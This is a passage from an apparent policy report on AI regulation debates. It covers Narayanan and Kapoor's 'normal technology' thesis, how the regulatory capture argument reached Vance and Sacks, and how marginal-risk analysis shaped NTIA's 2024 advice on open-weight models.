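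Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024). She argued that vague words are worse, and that Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves forecasting when they called a risk negligible. Probabilities also show how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts are useful for questions that events will settle within weeks, but it does not solve the problem of F and G, where events never settle the matter.

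The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that uncertainty about the risk should make both sides less confident. In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would make extinction more likely. The AI Futures Project made a similar objection, citing early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global coronavirus pandemic too speculative to prepare for. It said that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of being safe.

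Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule for a liberal state, but it is a political principle and does not reduce the danger. Their argument shows that no government should restrict AI merely because an expert has put the risk at 10%, but a government could still have good reasons to act on evidence that nobody has quantified.

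The April 2025 essay extended the argument by calling catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", unlike the risk of nuclear war, which further research cannot settle. The AI Futures Project replied that forecasters cannot agree on nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI risk is much more like the risk of nuclear war than the risk of an asteroid strike, because it depends on billions of future choices by people and companies. If so, governments should not expect research to settle it.

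### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials face a dilemma because measures against a superintelligence tend to put AI in a few hands under central control, while measures against ordinary misuse and corporate power tend to spread it more widely. They think a compromise is unlikely to work, so in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they ask governments to prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that will do some good, or at least no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They group the measures that build resilience under four headings.

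- Protecting democracy in general, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building up knowledge and expertise, through research funding, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical staff in government.
- Preparing for particular dangers, with early warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
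- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it, through open-weight releases, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend that governments pursue it cautiously and stay ready to change course. This is the weakest point in their advice because, although a government can amend a competition rule, it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open release is therefore risky by their own standard of robustness, though they would say that concentrating AI in a few firms is risky too.

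They also advise governments to reduce uncertainty by paying for research on questions that AI safety researchers have neglected, such as how criminals actually use AI, and by saying which kinds of evidence would change their decisions. They want officials to consider whether each AI policy would make evidence easier or harder to collect.

They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and well-funded organisations can afford the training. Malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and as training costs fell, the government would have to monitor more and more computers to enforce it. Nonproliferation would also be brittle. If most applications relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if someone leaked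 a model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have no other defence ready.

Most of this advice calls for governments to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor want sector regulators to make companies bear the cost of poor safety, as happened in meatpacking and aviation, and suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They also ask governments to help AI spread by digitising public records, training workers and clarifying liability. They warn against rules that class a whole field such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, because the tasks within it range from deciding claims to scanning documents. Ng's supporters would agree with that warning but probably not with the taxes.

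### "Extraordinary" intervention

Derek Thompson called the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed with them about jobs but disagreed about safety. He worried that AI would quickly become dangerous in many new areas, starting with cyberattacks and biology, because models gain abilities their developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

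Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month through the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what AI companies may release because criminals might misuse it. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

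They did not treat every measure they disliked as extraordinary. They put a rumoured executive order on voluntary pre-release tests near the bottom of the scale, and called export controls on chips modest. Full nonproliferation would go much further, because it would require the government to license models and restrict open-weight ones. But their third criterion is about procedure, so a licensing law that Congress passed after proper hearings would meet only the other two. The test is therefore a stronger argument against rule by presidential order than against regulating models.

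They acknowledge that the history they cite is mixed. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. But the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance, which the country accepted. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and even that worked only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most.

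Proponents of the normal-technology view argue that slow diffusion will keep AI from transforming employment overnight, but they concede that it does not protect anyone from computer attacks, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Safety depends instead on the balance between offence and defence, and they are cautiously optimistic about that balance. When worms began to spread through the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were protecting.

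The concession weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If attackers can adopt AI at once while hospitals and town councils take years, slow diffusion leaves the defenders weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying so when they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk. They want public investment in testing and repairing those systems, and accept that restricting access to the best models might help in the short run. Their position is therefore closer to Thompson's than the word "extraordinary" suggests, since a few months' delay could help a hospital that was using the time to repair its computers.

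Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may make information about biological attacks easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can act on each of these by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps, whether or not the attacker used AI. The LessWrong post describes biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI would only need to lower the skill required for an attack, without any rebellion by the machine. The two positions are closer than they appear, and the post acknowledges that the conclusions about resilience may hold despite its criticism. However, Narayanan and Kapoor count on protections that governments have yet to build.

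Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience would require Congress to pass laws and fund it, agencies to cooperate, and many local bodies to act. They write that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure have left the federal government bad at such work. They think restriction tempts people because a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, but they would rather repair the normal process than rely on such orders. However, governments have to decide now, and a remedy that depends on reforming Congress will do little to reassure anyone who expects dangerous capabilities within a year or two.

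### Who has taken it up?

Five months after the 2025 essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it had quickly become "the most influential thing either of us had ever done". They renamed their newsletter after the essay, which they began expanding into a book planned for 2027. Their opponents' behaviour supports the claim of influence, at least for public debate. The AI Futures Project remarked that circumstances had cast the two teams as foils, with Narayanan and Kapoor known for predicting slow AI and the AI Futures Project for predicting fast AI.

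The essay's title may have added to its popularity. The LessWrong critic suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Audrey Watters thinks the word "normal" invites acceptance. She relies on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and argued that scientists and engineers serve the interests of owners and government agencies because they cannot work without their support. A Prospect contributor who sympathised with the essay worried instead that "normal" implies AI will behave in ways people understand, which seemed doubtful after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok malfunctioned for about a day in May 2025.

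Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They cited the harm flattering chatbots had done to some users' mental health, which had surprised most observers, as the kind of effect institutions must be ready to handle. Their reply answers the objection in Prospect better than it answers Watters's. Their recommendations on the benefits of AI mostly treat wider use as the goal, so they offer little support to a teacher who wants to keep AI out of the classroom, the kind of reader Watters was addressing.

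In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They saw no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers. The closest example they cited was a letter in which members of Congress urged federal agencies to coordinate better on cyber risks, and they did not claim to have inspired it. Authors would usually mention officials who followed their advice, so the omission is fairly good evidence that they knew of no documented influence at the federal level.

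The US government mostly left the building of models unregulated, as Narayanan and Kapoor had advised. But their essay came out too late to cause the main decisions, since the senators wrote their roadmap in 2024 and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the United States usually regulates only after harm or a market failure has appeared, and they approved of regulators' existing emphasis on how people use AI. The continuation of that approach was a coincidence by the standard set out above. Narayanan had some access to senators, having spoken to them in 2023, but access alone does not make the influence plausible when officials already held the view.

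The guide suggests another reason this kind of influence would be hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They call this a very weak claim that many people share without ever having stated it. An official who would rather regulate hiring software than language models may have reached that position without reading them. Their stronger claim to official attention is an older idea, marginal risk, which is the extra danger a model adds to what people could already do. They say various policymakers and advisory bodies had found that idea useful before the essay appeared.

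## How did the regulatory capture argument reach the White House?

Officials publicly repeat the sceptics' regulatory capture argument in nearly the same words. On 14 September 2026, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them". He suspected regulatory capture and compared their requests to a Trojan horse, Business Standard reported.

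Economists developed the idea of regulatory capture long before anyone applied it to AI. In a review of the subject, the R Street Institute credits George Stigler with showing how small, organised groups win favourable laws by lobbying legislators. Bruce Yandle later described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, which churches supported on principle and illegal sellers supported because the bans brought them customers. In the AI version, researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers.

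### The argument in four steps

1. The leading AI companies stress extreme risks, such as human extinction.
2. Extreme risks seem to justify costly rules, such as a licence to train a model.
3. Small rivals and developers of open-weight models cannot bear the cost, so they leave the market or never enter it.
4. The rules therefore serve the companies that raised the alarm.

The argument has two forms. In the strong form, the companies invent or exaggerate the danger to get the rules. Steve Eisman, an investor who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, said on CNBC in September 2026 that AI companies had no protection against competitors and were trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable. In the weak form, the rules favour incumbents regardless of anyone's motives. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that responding to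 understandable worries about safety may lead lawmakers to expose the public to capture unwittingly, because lawmakers need expertise that the dominant companies have. The R Street review also notes that Yandle's alliances "need not be cynical".

The strong form requires evidence of what executives privately believe, which outsiders seldom have. Its supporters also have to explain why Hinton, Bengio and many other academics signed the extinction statement. At most, the companies amplified a fear that other people held sincerely. The weak form requires only evidence about costs, but those costs depend on how a rule is written. If a rule applies only to companies that spend vast sums on training, the third step fails.

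Neither form of the argument shows that the danger isn't real. A licensing requirement could entrench OpenAI and also prevent a catastrophe, and someone who thought a catastrophe was likely would accept the loss of competition. The argument therefore tends to persuade people who already doubt the risk.

### The licensing dispute of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw those licences. Brookings reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed him shortly afterwards.

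Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 10 June in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They already thought that nobody could enforce such a rule, a view they repeated in their 2025 essay. Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had needed 384 chips for 60 days, and they put the cost of training it below $1 million. At the lowest rental price they list, $1.44 an hour for each chip, the total is about $0.8 million, but at the highest, $4.10, it is about $2.3 million. They added that training an image classifier to the same standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

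Kapoor and Narayanan listed capture as the last of five harms that would follow from concentrating AI in a few licensed companies. They described the lobbying for licences as capture in itself. They expected licensing not only to close the market but also to give the licensed companies more power in policy debates, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. They did not claim that anyone had invented the danger, so they made the weak form of the capture argument.

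Their two main claims are hard to reconcile. If anyone can train a capable model cheaply and ignore the law, a licensing requirement can hardly give a few firms control of the market. They could answer that law-abiding rivals would drop out while criminals carried on, but the requirement would then still reduce the number of people building such models, as its supporters wanted.

Other experts opposed or doubted licensing without relying on the capture argument. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies, and recommended outside audits and reporting of harmful incidents. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) compared licensing for frontier models with drug approval and found a poor fit in several respects, partly because it is hard to define the product a regulator would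 approve. Congress never created the agency Altman proposed, and its members had reasons to hesitate besides fear of capture.

Ng made the strong form of the argument famous. On 30 October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists had used this fear to argue for damaging legislation, according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. Ng knew some of the people involved, and Business Insider noted that he had taught Altman at Stanford. But his claim was about motives, and by then people on every side were making similar claims. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites LeCun, Marcus, Tegmark and the technology podcast *All-In* as having discussed regulatory capture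 in 2023, so anyone in Washington could have picked up the idea from any of them.

### Vance and Sacks

Vance raised the regulatory capture argument at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, when he was a senator from Ohio. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he accepted that chatbots could help predators reach children, but worried that such concerns would justify premature rules that entrenched the existing companies. He said chief executives of large technology firms often came to talk about terrible dangers and urge Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that a law passed "under duress from the current incumbents" would work to their advantage.

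Vance put this to Morgan Reed, who led a trade association for small app developers. Reed agreed, though he called it normal behaviour for any company with a large compliance budget. Vance already had the idea when he came to the hearing, and the only source he gave for it was the executives. Ng and Narayanan had both spoken at Schumer's forums, but no evidence connects either man to Vance.

Vance also had older reasons to distrust large technology companies. Roll Call (2024) reported that he and the investor Peter Thiel had backed Rumble, a video site that competes with YouTube, and that he wanted to limit the legal immunity of social media firms. GZERO Media quoted him praising Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, for suing large technology companies. This history explains his position better than anything the academics wrote. On this report's grading scale, his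 agreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is a coincidence.

Other Republicans on the committee went further. Eric Schmitt of Missouri said at the same hearing that the Biden administration and the big companies had formed an "unholy alliance" to crowd out competitors, and that officials might use AI rules to silence their opponents. Reed told him that the firms able to win a licence would "just happen to be" those worth trillions of dollars. Later that month the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, published remarks under the title *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. The academics had written about markets and public debate, but the senators turned the argument against a Democratic president four months before an election. Trump picked Vance as his running mate four days after the hearing, and as vice president Vance raised the same suspicion at the Paris summit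 in February 2025.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the strong form of the argument. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature". According to 404 Media, Clark asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to the public's concerns. On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

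Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vance, which was surprising given what Vance had said about incumbents.

Sacks used the economists' term "regulatory capture" but cited no scholar. He co-hosts *All-In*, where the idea was already being discussed in 2023, long before he had a government post. His case shows how an argument can enter government with a person who already believes it. Academics may have helped make the term familiar in 2023, but nobody has shown that Sacks learned it from them.

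The argument returned in September 2026, after Coxon resigned and Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Ng told Bloomberg TV that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes". Vance made his Trojan horse remark the same month, but he had held that view for two years and had little need to get it from Ng.

### The same diagnosis from the other side

AI Now, which wants far more regulation, also argues that companies have used talk of extreme risk to shape policy to their advantage. Its policy expert Amba Kak told senators at the July 2024 hearing that companies should not "grade their own homework", but Vance directed his questions to Reed.

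In 2025, the AI Now Institute pointed out that companies had spent 2023 insisting they worried about safety and favoured regulation. When governments took up the extreme risks, it argued, they relied on voluntary, industry-led measures, and the new AI safety institutes in Britain and America worked with firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI. In its account, capture produced too few rules, and the attention to extinction distracted officials from enforcing existing laws. Birhane, Angius and colleagues made a similar case in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and catalogued the ways companies capture regulation.

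AI Now, like Gebru, disagrees with Ng about regulators. If any regulator will end up serving the firms it oversees, having few rules is safest. But if a well-funded regulator can stay independent, leaving the companies alone is the worst outcome, since they already hold the power. The capture argument alone is not enough to decide between these views.

### What the companies did

If the leading companies wanted costly rules, one would expect them to have backed such rules when legislators wrote them. The clearest test is how the companies responded to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety documentation and reviews from the largest developers.

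| Company | What it said about regulation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023 | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Google | Its chief executive called AI "too important not to regulate" | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg said in 2026 that competition and liability were incentive enough | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | Warned of severe risks and asked for safeguards | Opposed SB 1047 at first, then gave the amended bill hedged support |
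| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Accused others of seeking capture | Opposed SB 1047 and promised money to like-minded candidates |

AI Now noted that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against what AI Now considered a minor safety provision. This conduct counts heavily against the strong form, at least for OpenAI and Google, since a company that had frightened legislators in order to get rules would not then fight them. Defenders can reply that the companies wanted a federal licence and not a state law, or wanted only rules they could write themselves. Either reply makes the theory harder to test, because both support for a bill and opposition to it would count as evidence for the theory.

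Anthropic fits Sacks's charge better than the others. A month before his post, it endorsed SB 53, a narrower successor to the California bill, so it was promoting state regulation. But SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic, and doesn't cover most start-ups, so a company that wanted to burden its small rivals would have chosen a different law. Anthropic also had not won over the federal government it was supposedly capturing. By September 2026 the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

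Even opponents of central AI regulation have found little sign that technology companies seek rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Large companies have more often exploited existing rules.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in government, universities and advocacy groups who had watched the lobbying. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of these thought the companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers against competitors because they had not turned their products into successful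 businesses. Another said that such barriers hardly mattered when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars.

The first reason is out of date, since the leading companies now sell AI on a large scale. The second still holds for the most expensive models, which start-ups cannot afford to train even without regulation. It does not hold for cheaper models like Falcon, so the weak form of the argument is most convincing against a licence that also covers small developers. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, described a version of this argument in which a large company might ask legislators to turn its existing practices into law, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

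The interviewees thought companies influenced policy mainly by shaping what officials talk about, a method they named in 15 of the 17 interviews. In 13, they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Companies told policymakers, for example, that rules would make America lose its race with China, or that safety necessarily meant less innovation. Wei and colleagues noted that many firms supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. Most of the interviewees still did not think the companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that they had while the debate was still going on. Wei and colleagues also doubted that some companies' accusations of capture were sincere, citing examples that included Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, then at Meta.

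In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI to see whether businesses were swamping officials with technical evidence. Businesses supplied less evidence per comment than other groups, after adjusting for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. Their data do not cover what companies say in private meetings, which interviewees in the 2024 study considered more important.

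### The investors' version

Sacks and Vance had both invested in technology companies before they entered the White House, which suggests that the argument had a shorter route there than through the universities. Venture capitalists make their money from young companies, and the third step of the argument is that regulation would ruin those companies. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also announced that it would fund candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

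The content of Sacks's post also suggests that he did not take the argument from Narayanan and Kapoor, since it contained the warning about start-ups but none of their proposals for transparency. Eleven days after publishing their essay against licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor posted ideas for regulating generative AI that they had submitted to the federal government with colleagues from Stanford and Princeton. Five days later they argued that companies must publish transparency reports.

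Investors were therefore the more likely channel, but their influence is only plausible, because no order or official statement cites an investor's argument as its reason. Investors also do not all agree. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic against Sacks.

The argument's influence on policy is also doubtful. On the day Vance spoke of a Trojan horse, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax and asked on social media when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right, the companies were asking for rules that would destroy them, and the capture story is false. Vance suspected that the same rules would help them. Financial Express (2026) reported that Trump later phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a member of Trump's science council, while Huang was on stage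 at the *All-In* summit, and told him that America had to beat China. Vance also spoke of an arms race with China that day. Both men were wary of regulation even though they disagreed about who would gain from it, so competition with China probably explains their position better than capture does.

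## Did research on marginal risk change US policy on open-weight models?

Marginal risk is the extra danger a model adds to what people could already do. In 2024 a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adopted the idea in a report on open-weight models and cited the academics who had proposed it. The evidence of scholarly influence is stronger here than for the White House's talk of regulatory capture, which nobody has traced back to a scholar.

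Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging the marginal, or extra, risk of open foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people adapt to particular uses. The 25 authors included Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and employees of Meta, GitHub and Mozilla, which have a stake in open release.

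They began with the differences between open models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The developer of an open model cannot recall it or see how people adapt and use it on their own computers. A hospital can therefore use an open model without sending patient records to an outside company, and scientists can repeat an experiment after a company would have retired a closed model. But a criminal can also remove the safeguards and work unobserved.

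### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the method to one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out and what resources that person has, since a lone hacker and a government agency work differently.
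2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that would occur if there were no open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. One that lets people do something new, or do so much of it that the defences fail, adds a good deal.
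5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, by improving old defences or building new ones, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The marginal risk of an open model depends on whether an analyst compares the model with the world as it is or with a hypothetical world in which the developer released the same model in closed form. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to make the second comparison carefully and not assume that closed models are safe, because users get around their safeguards too.

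### Phishing, step by step

Spear phishing is fraud by an email tailored to one person, usually to get a password or money. It is a good case to follow through all six steps because Kapoor and colleagues use it repeatedly as an example and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also covers it.

One possible threat is a small criminal gang that runs an open model on its own computers to write thousands of personalised fraudulent emails. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate analysis, since it can already pay people to write such emails. The existing risk is considerable, because criminals sent these emails long before language models existed. Existing defences include filters in email programs and operating systems, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

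The evidence of marginal risk is mixed. If filters stop machine-written emails as reliably as human ones, the open model adds little risk. It does save the gang a lot of work compared with writing by hand, but much less compared with using a closed chatbot, which will also write a persuasive email for someone posing as a marketer. However, the company behind the chatbot can close the gang's account. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers misusing its models, and that it couldn't have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

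On ease of defence, email companies can improve their filters, as NTIA also suggested. The main assumptions are that filters will keep up as models get better at imitating colleagues, and that the volume of fraud will not overwhelm the people who investigate it.

NTIA was more worried than this analysis might suggest, writing that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights would add in the near term. Kapoor and colleagues used the same threat as an example of one that existing measures can deal with. The method therefore helps identify the source of such disagreements, in this case how much to trust the filters, but doesn't settle them.

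### What the earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. The studies covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Six were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that this did not make the studies wrong, but that on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

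On biological weapons, for example, one group had found that an open model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was already online, and cited two studies in which language models gave users no significant advantage over the internet. Those studies tested models available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

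The paper also includes two preliminary analyses of its own, with opposite results.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for weak points to attack | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Free scanning tools already exist, and an attacker needs only one flaw | Photoshop has long served this purpose; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
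| Existing defences | Several layers of security, and payments to people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real incidents; non-experts can now depict a chosen person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems better | Hard, since the models run on a phone; the best target is distribution |
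| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance does not shift sharply | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The finding on intimate images shows that marginal-risk analysis doesn't always favour open models. It also supports the case made by critics who focus on present harms, because the clearest added danger was already hurting people, most of them women.

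In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its closed Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If an open model gained the same skill before most organisations had repaired their systems, the 2024 conclusion about software flaws would no longer hold. Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models and defences changed.

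They also acknowledged that the method does not weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot show whether a model should be released, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they excluded "speculative AI takeover scenarios." The method therefore applies to catastrophic misuse but not to loss of control.

### The NTIA report

Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president on powerful models with widely available weights. The department gave the job to NTIA, its agency that advises on telecommunications and the internet. NTIA published its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February 2024, a day before the date on the Kapoor paper. The idea of marginal risk was already public by then. *Towards a Framework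 for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a December 2023 policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models against closed ones or older technologies.

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published its report on 30 July 2024. It defined marginal risks and benefits as the "additional risks and benefits that widely available model weights introduce" compared with closed models or other technologies. It counted a risk as marginal only if open models posed more of it than closed models, large models posed more of it than search engines, other technology or smaller AI models, and future open models posed more of it than the open models already in circulation.

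NTIA concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) recommended monitoring without mandated restrictions. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each danger, and act if a model crossed one. In the meantime, the government should support open models, for instance through subsidies.

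An appendix to the report gives an example of how the thresholds might work. Officials would ask how much education a person needed to build a weapon with AI's help, and how hard the materials were to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, they should consider restricting the materials alone. NTIA presented this as a template and left the real thresholds to specialists. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

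Biden's order had listed escape from human control among the dangers of powerful models. NTIA addressed this risk mainly in an endnote, calling it "as-yet speculative" and saying the agency could not yet discuss it meaningfully. Kapoor and colleagues had taken a similar position, but NTIA added that open models raise special concerns because users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended.

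### How much of it came from the academics?

The influence on NTIA's method is documented. NTIA cites the Kapoor paper in the endnote supporting its choice of marginal risk and in at least six other notes on particular points, including intimate images and the chance that hackers will not bother to change their tools. In their comment, Bommasani and his co-signatories asked NTIA to measure risk relative to closed models or to older technologies "like search engines". NTIA made the same two comparisons and also used search engines as an example.

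Support for the marginal risk framework extended beyond academics. NTIA wrote that "Public commenters generally agreed that a marginal risk and benefit analysis framework is appropriate", and its endnote quotes 17 comments in support. About half came from companies or business associations, including Microsoft, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce. Databricks, a software company, used the term to argue that developers should be free to release even the most capable models. Some of the comments were not independent of the paper, since GitHub, Mozilla, Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology all had employees among its authors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological threats and had no product to sell, also supported the framework and credited Kapoor by name.

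The paper by Kapoor and colleagues may have influenced NTIA's advice, but this is not established. The finding that research was insufficient appears in both documents, and NTIA followed the paper in asking whether a defence further downstream, such as a control on materials, would work better than a limit on weights. But Meta and the business associations were also pressing NTIA not to single out open models, and NTIA described its approach as following a long American tradition of wide access to digital technology. Even without the paper, NTIA would probably have advised against restrictions. The paper gave officials a reason they could defend to people on both sides, and may also have contributed the part of the advice that kept restrictions possible.

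NTIA's advice did not change any rule. The government did not restrict open weights before the report, and NTIA recommended that it keep that policy and monitor the models more closely.

### A baseline that rises

Marginal analysis can miss a large increase in risk that arrives in steps too small to worry officials. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of fraud 2% more common than it was just before the release. An analyst who compares each model with the situation the month before will call every release minor, but after 20 releases fraud will have risen by almost 50% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49).

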